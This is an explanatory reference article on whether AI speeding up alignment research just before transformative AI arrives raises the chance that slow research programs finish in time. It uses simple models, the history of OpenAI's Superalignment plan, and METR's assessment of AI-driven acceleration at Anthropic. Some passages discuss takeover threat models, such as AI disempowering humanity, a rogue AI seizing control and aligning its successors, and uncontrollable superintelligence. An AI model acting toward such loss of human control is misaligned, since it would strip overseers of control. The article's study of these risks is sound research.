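# Does AI help make alignment research more likely to finish before transformative AI arrives?

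## What it means for alignment research to finish in time

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Much of it aims to have methods ready before transformative AI, which is AI capable enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, because mistakes with such a powerful system may be hard to undo. Some research programs could take decades, but several people who build AI expect something close to transformative AI within a few years. Whether the slow programs can still matter depends partly on how much of the work AI can do shortly before transformative AI arrives.

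An alignment program here means a line of research with a definite goal that would help make advanced AI systems do what people intend. The arrival date, T, is the number of years from now until transformative AI exists, and the completion date, D, is the number of years from now until the program reaches its goal. The program finishes in time if D is at most T. This standard is generous, because nobody would have time to adopt a method completed the day before transformative AI arrived. Reaching the goal can also require persuading others that the answer is right. *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's 2023 plan for aligning AI much smarter than people, counted the problem as solved only if the evidence would convince other researchers in machine learning and safety.

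The required work, W, is the number of years the program would take at today's speed with no further help from AI. If no further help comes, D equals W.

### Empirical, mathematical and conceptual work

Alignment research programs differ in how people can tell good work from bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by this difference in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), and the difference matters a good deal for what AI can take over.

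Empirical alignment researchers test ideas by experimenting on AI systems. For example, to train deception out of a language model, they measure how often it deceives on a public benchmark, retrain it with a new method, measure again, and check that it has not become worse at other tasks. The benchmark measures honesty only imperfectly, but it produces results within hours or days.

In mathematical work, a proof settles the matter. One program of this kind looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems stating that a safety procedure will make a system meet some specification in the limit, provided that the procedure has enough good human data, training time and network capacity. Other mathematicians can check such a theorem line by line. (Whether a guarantee "in the limit" says much about a real system with finite resources is a separate matter, and the proof doesn't settle it.)

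Conceptual research is work that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle, so people must judge it by thinking about it. The usual example in alignment is agent foundations, which studies in mathematical terms what agents, goals and optimization are. Much of the difficulty comes before the mathematics, in deciding what should count as a goal, because a correct theorem about the wrong definition is of little use. Agent foundations therefore mixes conceptual and mathematical work, as do most theoretical programs, meaning those that seek definitions, theorems and explanations. Carlsmith groups mathematics with ordinary science because both have strong methods for checking results. He puts philosophy and futurism on the conceptual side, where he thinks humanity's record of reaching agreement is much weaker.

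### Why a slow program looks nearly worthless

Suppose a theoretical program needs 30 years (D = 30) and transformative AI is five years away (T = 5). The program would finish 25 years too late. Even if doubling its staff doubled its speed, it would still finish ten years too late.

The program is nearly worthless rather than completely worthless because nobody knows T, the time until transformative AI arrives. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that T is more than thirty years should value the program at about a twentieth of what it would be worth if it were guaranteed time to finish. Unfinished work may also have some value. Empirical programs tend to produce useful results along the way, since a training method that halves deception is useful this year. A program that aims for a correct definition and the theorems that rest on it may deliver most of its value at the end.

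People in the field drew this conclusion early. *Engaging Seriously with Short Timelines*, a forum post written when GPT-style language models were new, warned that if transformative AI is near, there might be no time for provably safe AI. It urged work on theory that researchers could quickly apply to neural networks.

Forecast timelines have since become much shorter. Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60 percent chance that AI research and development will run without human involvement by the end of that year. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if development does not slow down.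 Automated AI research and superintelligence are not quite the same milestones as transformative AI, but most accounts place them close to it. Given these forecasts, working on a research program that needs decades of human effort looks like a poor use of a career.

### The reply

The calculation above assumes that the program moves at the same speed throughout. The reply denies this. In premises, it runs as follows.

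1. AI systems can do useful alignment research before any AI system is transformative.
2. They do more of that research, and do it better, as they become more capable.
3. So alignment research is fastest just before transformative AI arrives, whether arrival comes early or late.

As AI becomes more capable, it gets closer to being transformative and also becomes more helpful to alignment research. If transformative AI takes twenty years longer than expected, the period when AI helps most also shifts by about twenty years, so it still comes at the end of the time available.

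The acceleration window, *a*, is the years before arrival in which AI speeds up alignment research substantially. The speed multiplier, *m*, is how many years of unassisted progress a program makes in one calendar year with AI help. A program with a multiplier of 4 does four years of work in one calendar year, three more than it otherwise would. Those extra years, summed over the window, are the added research time, B. The program finishes in time if W is no greater than T + B, so a large B could let a program finish in time even if W is greater than T. B depends on the length of the window and the size of the multiplier, and nobody knows either well.

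The third premise does not follow from the other two alone. Someone has to assign the AI systems to alignment rather than to improving AI, and people have to be able to trust what the systems produce. Alignment research as a whole could also speed up without speeding up a particular program, if the AI systems are good at running experiments and poor at judging definitions. The first two premises are better supported. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), for instance, AI agents devised training methods that reduced deception and other measurable failures, and the best of these methods beat those of experienced human researchers. This supports the first premise for empirical work on problems that already have a benchmark.

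### Where the argument came from

People were discussing a version of this idea before AI systems could do much research. A 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, supposed that most alignment work would happen in the last few years before the deadline, which it called "final crunch time". It argued that, if so, people working in 2021 should mostly be equipping whoever would do the work at the end.

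In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that researchers aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In the software business, the term means the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike used it to mean an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. He gave several reasons for pursuing this first and leaving the full problem for later. People might not be able to find a complete solution unaided. The system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines can work faster and try more things at once, and it would not need access to the open internet. Judging an idea is also often easier than having one, so people could ask a model for a hundred proposals, or a million, and keep the best. Leike thought that a shortage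 of talent was the main limit on alignment research, and that automation would let an organization make more progress by using more computing power.

He also recognized that empirical alignment research looks much like ordinary machine learning research from day to day, so a system that could do one could probably do the other. Such a system might speed up AI progress more than alignment. He answered that automated machine learning research was probably coming anyway.

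OpenAI adopted the plan on a large scale in July 2023. Its new Superalignment team, led by Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. To build the first such researcher, the team planned to develop a training method that worked even on tasks people find hard to judge, search the resulting model's behavior and internals for problems, and test the whole process on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that July. Leike defended the plan and its deadline that month in an AXRP interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

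The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group, then about 25 people. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that its computing budget never came close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of the sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. This is fairly direct evidence about whether a company will give computing power to an automated alignment researcher when it could use the same chips for products, though it doesn't test whether such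 a researcher would work.

Also in 2023, Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much research such a plan might produce. He imagined a cautious group of developers, some months ahead of its rivals, that keeps its lead until its systems are very productive, then stops advancing capabilities and uses the whole lead for alignment research. If 100 tokens of model output (a token is a word or piece of a word) equal one second of a human researcher's work, each month of lead gives the equivalent of about 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. Finnveden said he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. He also thought having to rely on this would be frightening, because by the time AI speeds up alignment more than threefold, superintelligence would be only months or years off.

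Two years later, in an essay on "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith described two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI systems do better work on making AI more capable, which produces still better systems. In the safety loop, people use AI systems that they can use safely to work on alignment, security and risk evaluation, and that work lets them safely use more capable systems for the same purposes. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If alignment research stays limited by slow and scarce human labor but capabilities research does not, Carlsmith expects disaster, unless alignment is fairly easy or people hold capabilities back. His hope rests on a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems can help enormously but cannot disempower humanity. He is not sure that this range exists, or that developers would stay in it for long.

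Carlsmith also adopted Leike's idea of a minimal viable product, but set a higher bar. His version is AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building this should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could build this AI first and then have its help with the superintelligence.

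### Bob and Alice

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, Michael Dickens describes a two-step plan he calls "alignment bootstrapping": develop AI that can do AI research but cannot yet threaten humanity's existence, then use it to speed up alignment research. He doubts that companies will take the second step. Companies already have staff with human-level intelligence and assign only a small share of them to alignment. He expects a company with a rival a few months behind to use its AI systems the same way.

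A commenter replied that a small share might be enough. If a company keeps 5 percent of its resources on alignment, that 5 percent will become more powerful as AI improves, just as the problem becomes harder. The commenter then restated the dispute as an imagined conversation. Bob thinks there will not be enough time to solve alignment, because AI systems will automate AI research and progress will be very fast. Alice answers that the same systems could speed up alignment work too, so it isn't clear that the faster pace changes much. Alignment might speed up by a similar amount, or by more if a shortage of computing power holds back capabilities research.

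Alice's answer works against Bob, but it doesn't show that a thirty-year program would finish in time. If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, a program that would have finished too late with no AI help on either side will still finish too late. To finish in time, it has to gain more from AI than capabilities research does, or people have to slow capabilities research down near the end.

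### Who relies on the argument, and who rejects it

The leading laboratories rely on alignment bootstrapping. Dickens finds it in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in those that several safety researchers have written independently. OpenAI has returned to the idea without the Superalignment team. Fortune (2026) reported that the company says it is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, lists "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's top priorities. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalize from their training to new situations, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI. But he does not think that speeding up alignment research is enough. He wants voluntary slowdowns to become common, and believes that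 no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Christiano is in a similar position. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, leaving the hope that AI systems will work out the answer while rapidly improving themselves. He also wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's message as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can.

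The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work in agent foundations, rejects the argument most clearly. As Carlsmith understands them, its leaders deny the form of the first premise that the argument needs, because they think AI labor will be unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment. On his reading, they also think this progress would require humans with enhanced intelligence, and a long global pause to work out how to enhance them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives MIRI's view that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction, and calls for an aggressive policy response. Dickens accepts more of the argument, but puts the chance that everyone dies above 50 percent even if companies carry out bootstrapping as their plans describe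 it.

Carlsmith agrees that a pause would be valuable but doubts that anyone will achieve a long one. He thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI labor before seriously trying to use it.

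## How help from AI near its arrival changes the chance of finishing

A program that gets no help from AI makes T years of progress before transformative AI arrives, one year's worth in each calendar year. With help it makes T + B, where B is the added research time. It finishes in time if that total is at least as large as the required work, so its chance of finishing is

P(W ≤ T + B).

With no help, B is zero and the chance is P(W ≤ T). The model is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers in the examples only show how it behaves. AI probably speeds up capabilities research too, which brings arrival closer. T is the arrival date with that effect included.

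### An example with four arrival dates

Suppose a program needs 18 years of work (W = 18), and T is equally likely to be 5, 10, 20 or 30. Without AI help, the program finishes in time if T is 20 or 30, so it has a 50 percent chance.

Suppose AI doubles the program's speed from four years before arrival until two years before, then raises it to five times the original speed for the last two years. The first two years produce four years of progress, a gain of two, and the last two produce ten, a gain of eight. B is therefore 10 regardless of T, and the chance of finishing rises to 75 percent.

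All of the improvement comes from the case where T is 10. The program runs at its ordinary speed for six years and does four years of work in the next two. It then has eight years of work left, which takes 1.6 years at five times its ordinary speed. It finishes after 9.6 years, about five months before transformative AI arrives. If T is 5, the program has done only 15 of its 18 years of work by the time transformative AI arrives. If T is 20 or 30, it would have finished without AI's help.

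AI help changes the outcome only if transformative AI would arrive before the program finished unaided, and by no more than B years. The help therefore raises the chance of finishing in time by the probability that T falls in that window, which here runs from year 8 to year 18. For someone who puts 2 percent on each of those ten years, the increase is 20 percentage points. For someone who is sure that transformative AI is less than five years away, there is no increase, because B would have to be more than 13. The thirty-year program from the previous section would need a B of 25 if transformative AI were five years away.

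With only four possible dates, the results vary a good deal with the length of the program. AI help would raise a 14-year program's chance of finishing from 50 to 100 percent but leave a 45-year program's chance at zero. W is also hard to estimate for any real program, so a serious calculation would average over many values of both W and T.

### The same speed-up at fixed dates

Ten extra years of research may not raise the chance of finishing if they come on fixed calendar dates. Suppose the same speed-up came on such dates, with double speed in years 16 to 18 and five times the speed in years 18 to 20, for example because a new proof-checking tool was due in a known year. If T is 5 or 10, transformative AI arrives before the help starts, and if T is 20 or 30, the program has enough time without the help, so the chance of finishing stays at 50 percent.

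| Arrival date T | Years of work done by arrival, no AI help | Speed-up in the four years before arrival | Speed-up in years 16 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of finishing 18 years of work | 50% | 75% | 50% |

With the fixed dates, the program would need 17 years to reach its goal, so D is 17 whatever T is. When help comes just before arrival, D depends on T. It is 9.6 if T is 10, 17 if T is 20, and 18 if T is 30, where the program finishes eight years before the help starts. Of these three cases, the timing of help changes whether the program finishes before arrival only when T is 10.

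A speed-up at a fixed date could raise the chance of finishing just as much if it came soon enough. In years 6 to 10, for example, it would also raise the chance to 75 percent. But that timing would be luck, whereas AI help can be expected to come at the right time because the same growth in capability produces both the help and the deadline.

### A multiplier that grows smoothly

AI help probably won't arrive in two steps. Suppose instead that the speed multiplier grows exponentially, from 1 at the start of the acceleration window to M at arrival. When s years of the window have passed, the multiplier is M^(s/a), where a is the length of the window. Adding up the progress over the whole window (that is, integrating from s = 0 to s = a) gives a(M − 1)/ln M years of work, where ln is the natural logarithm. The program would have done a years of work in that time anyway, so

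B = a((M − 1)/ln M − 1).

For a four-year window, B is about 3.3 years if the multiplier ends at 3 and 11.6 years if it ends at 10. The table gives B in years for some other cases.

| Multiplier at arrival, M | One-year window | Two-year window | Four-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 15.1 | 30.1 |

For a given M, B is proportional to the length of the window. In the four-date example, the program needs a B of at least 8 to finish when T is 10. With a four-year window, the multiplier would have to reach about 6.7 by the end. If it reached only 3, the program would still be almost five years short, and AI help would not change its chance of finishing.

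Much of the gain also comes late. With a four-year window and a final multiplier of 10, the program does nearly half of the window's work in the last year. If it had to go back to its ordinary speed for that year, perhaps because people no longer trusted the AI systems enough to use them, B would fall from 11.6 years to 5.0. A program that relies on the last year leaves little time to check or adopt its results.

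*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses something close to exponential growth for coding. Its simplest model assumes that the factor by which AI multiplies programmers' speed, minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the doubling time at about five months. If alignment research followed the same curve and reached a multiplier of 10 at arrival, B would be about 5.4 years, with four fifths of it gained in the last twelve months. A doubling time of ten months would double B. So for a given final multiplier, faster growth in AI's usefulness means less added research time, because the program spends less time at each intermediate speed.

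Coding is only part of research, so speeding it up speeds up research as a whole by less. The forecasters' curve is therefore a better guide to the shape of the growth than to how large the multiplier for a whole research program will get.

### Whether there is a window

All of this assumes that AI can help a great deal before it is too late. Carlsmith argues that it probably can. He expects that any AI system that could take control from people could also do alignment research as well as the top human experts. He adds that a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, presumably so that its successors would share its goals. So someone probably has AI that can do the research for at least some period before a loss of control.

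That is a decent reason to expect a window, but "some period" could mean three years or a week. The argument is also about what the AI systems are able to do, and people may fail to get them to do it. Carlsmith's deadline is a loss of control, which might come somewhat later than transformative AI.

Carlsmith recognizes in *AI for AI safety* that the "sweet spot" he hopes for might not exist, in which case a is zero, and so is B. Or it might be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can use it. AI could also automate capabilities research long before it can do much for safety.

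Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, described an extreme version of this last problem in a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. AI systems might be brilliant at AI research and poor at everything else. For instance, they might only be good at making the next models learn more from less data. People could then know that superintelligence was six months away but have no AI able to help them prepare. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that such a narrow system wouldn't be very troubling in itself. Cotra answered that it could still stumble on a training method that quickly produced a much more general system.

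Cotra thinks using AI to make later AI safe requires a window of at least six months to a year, and that people must be able to see it coming. If AI went from useful to superintelligent in days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice in time. She suggests the default path from automated AI research to a superintelligence nobody can control might take about 12 months.

By the formula above, a one-year window that ends at a multiplier of 10 adds 2.9 years of research. This is useful but far too little to finish the 18-year program when T is 10. Finishing it with a one-year window would require a multiplier that rises to about 32 or stays at 9 for the entire year.

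### Lengthening the window

Developers could also stay in the window longer by holding back capabilities. In the four-date example, the program falls three years of work short when T is 5. A three-year delay at today's speed of research would close that gap, as would a delay of about seven months just before arrival, when the program runs at five times its ordinary speed.

Carlsmith makes the same point without numbers. If people can hold AI back for only a limited time, a pause inside the window lets them spend that time on research with very capable AI, while an earlier pause mostly gives them more human research. Cotra hopes for a pause at about the time of that window because she thinks 12 months is too short to get everything in order.

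Carlsmith gives several good reasons not to save all the restraint for the end, though. The systems are more dangerous by then. An early pause might also make a later one easier, since governments and companies would have had practice at coordinating. And the arithmetic supports a late pause only if the pause happens, but a developer who races ahead while promising to stop at the last moment gives others little reason to believe that promise.

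### Early arrival and short windows

The four-date example gave the program the same four-year window in every case. This is probably the least realistic thing about it.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, Forethought expects only "limited time" to use human-level AI under human control before superintelligence arrives. In the 2045 world, it expects slower progress after automation, and perhaps a chance to use a great deal of this AI labor along the way. The comparison covers the period after full automation, which falls at the end of the acceleration window or just after it, depending on when one considers transformative AI to have arrived. But the same reasons seem to apply to the years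 before full automation.

Forethought gives two reasons to expect that takeoff, the period of rapid improvement around human-level AI, would be faster if it came earlier. The first is that AI can improve AI through better software, better chip designs and more chip production, and it will probably automate the fastest of these first. An early takeoff would therefore run mostly on software, which can improve very quickly. The second is that if each improvement in AI is harder, slower or more expensive to make, human-level AI takes longer to arrive and progress beyond it is slower too.

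Suppose the window is half as long when T is 10, so that AI doubles the program's speed for one year and makes it five times as fast for another. B falls to 5, and the program doesn't finish because it has done only 15 of its 18 years of work when transformative AI arrives. The chance of finishing falls back to 50 percent, and the whole gain is lost. Longer windows at T = 20 and T = 30 can't make up for this, because the program would finish in those cases anyway.

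A much longer program might benefit from the same pattern. If W is 38, it has no chance of finishing unaided and a 25 percent chance if B is 10 in every case. If the window is twice as long when T is 20 or 30, B is 20 in those cases, and the chance rises to 50 percent. So if late arrival brings a slower takeoff, AI help may raise the chance of finishing more for some very slow programs than for medium-length ones, as long as AI can do the work at all.

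#### Does early arrival really mean a short window?

An older model, in Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), helps explain why people disagree about this. It measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. For tasks within AI research, Davidson gave a 10 percent chance that this takes less than one year, a 30 percent chance of less than three, and a 70 percent chance of less than ten. He guessed that once AI could do 20 percent of the work in AI research, it would speed up the research by a factor of about 1.3. His interval is therefore a fair stand-in for the acceleration window.

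Davidson reasoned that if human-level AI is easier to build than people think, AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks can't be much easier. In that case, human-level AI arrives early and the window is short, as Forethought expects. When he assumed that training human-level AI would take a hundred-thousandth of the computation in his main estimate, the chance of going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks across the whole economy within a year rose from 25 to 40 percent.

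But he also found a link in the other direction. For a given difficulty of human-level AI, if AI becomes useful for AI research unusually early, the window is long but human-level AI also arrives sooner, because AI has been speeding up capabilities research for longer. In his model, a takeoff two years longer brought human-level AI about three years closer.

In that trade, an alignment program loses three ordinary years and gets two more years of window. Under the smooth formula, it gains overall only if the multiplier ends above about 5. It gains almost three years of work if the final multiplier is 10, and loses more than one if it is 3.

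The answer depends on why someone is unsure about T. Early arrival suggests a short window if they mostly don't know how hard transformative AI is to build, and a long one if they mostly don't know how soon AI will start to help with its own development. Disagreements about arrival dates seem to be more often about how hard it is to build, which favors Forethought's view, but not by much.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also links early arrival with fast takeoff. In about 17 percent of all its simulations, research sped up after full automation at least as quickly as in the group's earlier, faster forecast. The figure was 35 percent among simulations in which AI outperformed the best human programmers by 2027. Part of this link comes from the forecasters' assumption that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in choosing good experiments.

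Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right. He suspects that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because the world would have vast amounts of computing power by then. The first methods to reach the key thresholds would probably also use computing power inefficiently, leaving room for quick improvements. If he is right, late arrival would also bring a short window. That wouldn't lower the 18-year program's chance of finishing when T is 20 or 30, but it would remove most of the 38-year program's chance.

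More computing power might also let people run more AI researchers at once, so a late window could have a higher multiplier even if it is short. Whether the extra researchers can make up for lost calendar time depends on how much of the program has to be done in sequence.

### When part of the window has passed

If transformative AI is very close, part of the period just before its arrival has already passed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the assessment but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra interprets the public version as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained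 rate from before AI contributed much. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This is evidence about capabilities research at one company, and an alignment program may have had much less help from AI so far.

If a program has already had such help, though, the part of the window that has passed adds nothing new, because W counts the remaining work at today's speed, which includes whatever AI already contributes. Suppose the multiplier grows from 1 to 10 over four years, and three of those years have passed. The program already runs at 5.6 times its unassisted speed and will speed up by a further factor of only 1.8 in the last year, so B is about four months, measured at today's speed.

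By contrast, a program that has barely used AI can still get most of a large speed-up at once, even with one year left, if AI systems can already do its kind of work and it starts using them. In this example, it would do about 7.6 years of work in that last year, which would be enough to finish only if it had already done at least about 10.4 of its 18 years of work.

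## How much faster researchers work with AI, and what limits the gain

The examples so far assumed multipliers of 2, 5 or 10, but nobody has measured the multiplier for an alignment program. The best evidence is about capabilities research at one company and about technical workers in general. Nearly all of it concerns people using AI tools rather than AI agents doing research alone.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

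Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year started from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from mid-August to late October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

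The public part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the most recent internal models. Based on public models alone, one could also argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

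The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the distribution of benchmark task difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes every developer's models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

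Most of the METR team concluded, based on all this and on evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. Even 1.3 is the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

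METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it is much less sure how much AI explains. Its guess for October 2026 is about 80 percent, though it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

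Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted material including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The 80 percent figure is therefore a judgment about evidence that almost nobody outside Anthropic can examine.

The public figures aren't necessarily too high. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

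For an alignment program, the kind of task matters more than the width of the interval. METR's estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Alignment research includes well-specified tasks, such as reducing a model's score on a deception benchmark, and much messier ones, such as deciding what should count as a goal in agent foundations.

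### What people report about their own work

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa reports one concrete reason to believe in a large gain. A researcher told METR that people skipped some experiments when a single idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

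METR had already run a more careful survey between February and April 2026, asking 349 technical workers how AI tools had changed their work. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent estimated that the same tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. METR also asked three questions about how much AI had increased the value of their work to them, their team or their managers, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

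One of the value questions was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as their past month's work, which is close to the definition of the multiplier *m*. Another was how the value had changed over time. The median respondent put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027.

The gap between speed and value arises partly because AI changes which tasks people do. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data far faster than they could by hand. But without AI they would never have built it, and it improves the project only slightly. Adding up the hours saved therefore overstates the benefit, because it values the dashboard by the time it would have taken to build by hand.

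Even the value figures are probably too high, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a trial by METR (2025), experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them faster. On average, they overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown result is out of date, but there is less reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

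Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and enthusiasts were presumably more likely to answer. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Surveys inside companies have also had problems. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of two earlier Claude models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of one such survey and objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

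Randomized trials would be better evidence, but they now tend to underestimate the speedup. In a trial by METR (2026), 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound.

A multiplier between 1.4 and 2 is therefore a somewhat generous estimate for technical workers in early 2026, though it may be too low for people who now have access to an AI lab's best internal models.

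### Amdahl's law

People can be very fast at part of their work without the whole of it going much faster. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose a project takes one year, and AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast. That part now takes p/s of a year, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up of the whole project is the old time divided by the new:

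speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI makes 80 percent of the work on a one-year project ten times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of a year, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did that 80 percent instantly, the rest would still take a fifth of a year, so the speed-up can't exceed 5.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI makes it 3 times as fast | AI makes it 10 times as fast | AI does it instantly |
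|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI is fast at the tasks it can do, making it faster at them adds little to the program's overall speed. If AI covers 80 percent of the work, going from ten times as fast to a hundred times raises the overall speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8. Covering 90 percent of the work at ten times the speed raises it to 5.3. An overall speedup of 10, like the one used for several estimates of B above, requires AI to speed up more than nine tenths of the program's work.

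The law is consistent with the survey. If AI makes people three times as fast at between 43 and 75 percent of their work and doesn't help with the rest, they work 1.4 to 2 times as fast overall. The law could also account for Anthropic's numbers, since doing 55 percent of the work twelve times as fast doubles the overall pace. These shares are only the values that make the formula match the figures, and METR's point about dashboards explains some of the same gap.

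Amdahl's law models a project as a fixed sequence of steps. But researchers can start a second experiment while the first is running, which weakens the limit for a team with many projects. This helps less in theoretical work, where a step often depends on the one before. Researchers can also change their methods to do more of whatever AI has made faster.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's code output shows how much that last possibility matters. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI speeds up only coding. If every research result needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, Amdahl's law would limit research to twice its old pace. Code output could not more than double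 either, because researchers would have no use for the extra code.

An eightfold increase therefore means that researchers are using more code for each result, or that much of the new code is worth little. Economists have a standard way of describing the first case. In the simplest version, the Cobb–Douglas model, research output is proportional to

(code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5,

where the exponents are the shares of time that each kind of work took before AI. In this model, people who divide their time sensibly keep spending half of it on code. Other work stays the same, code rises by a factor of 8, and research output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

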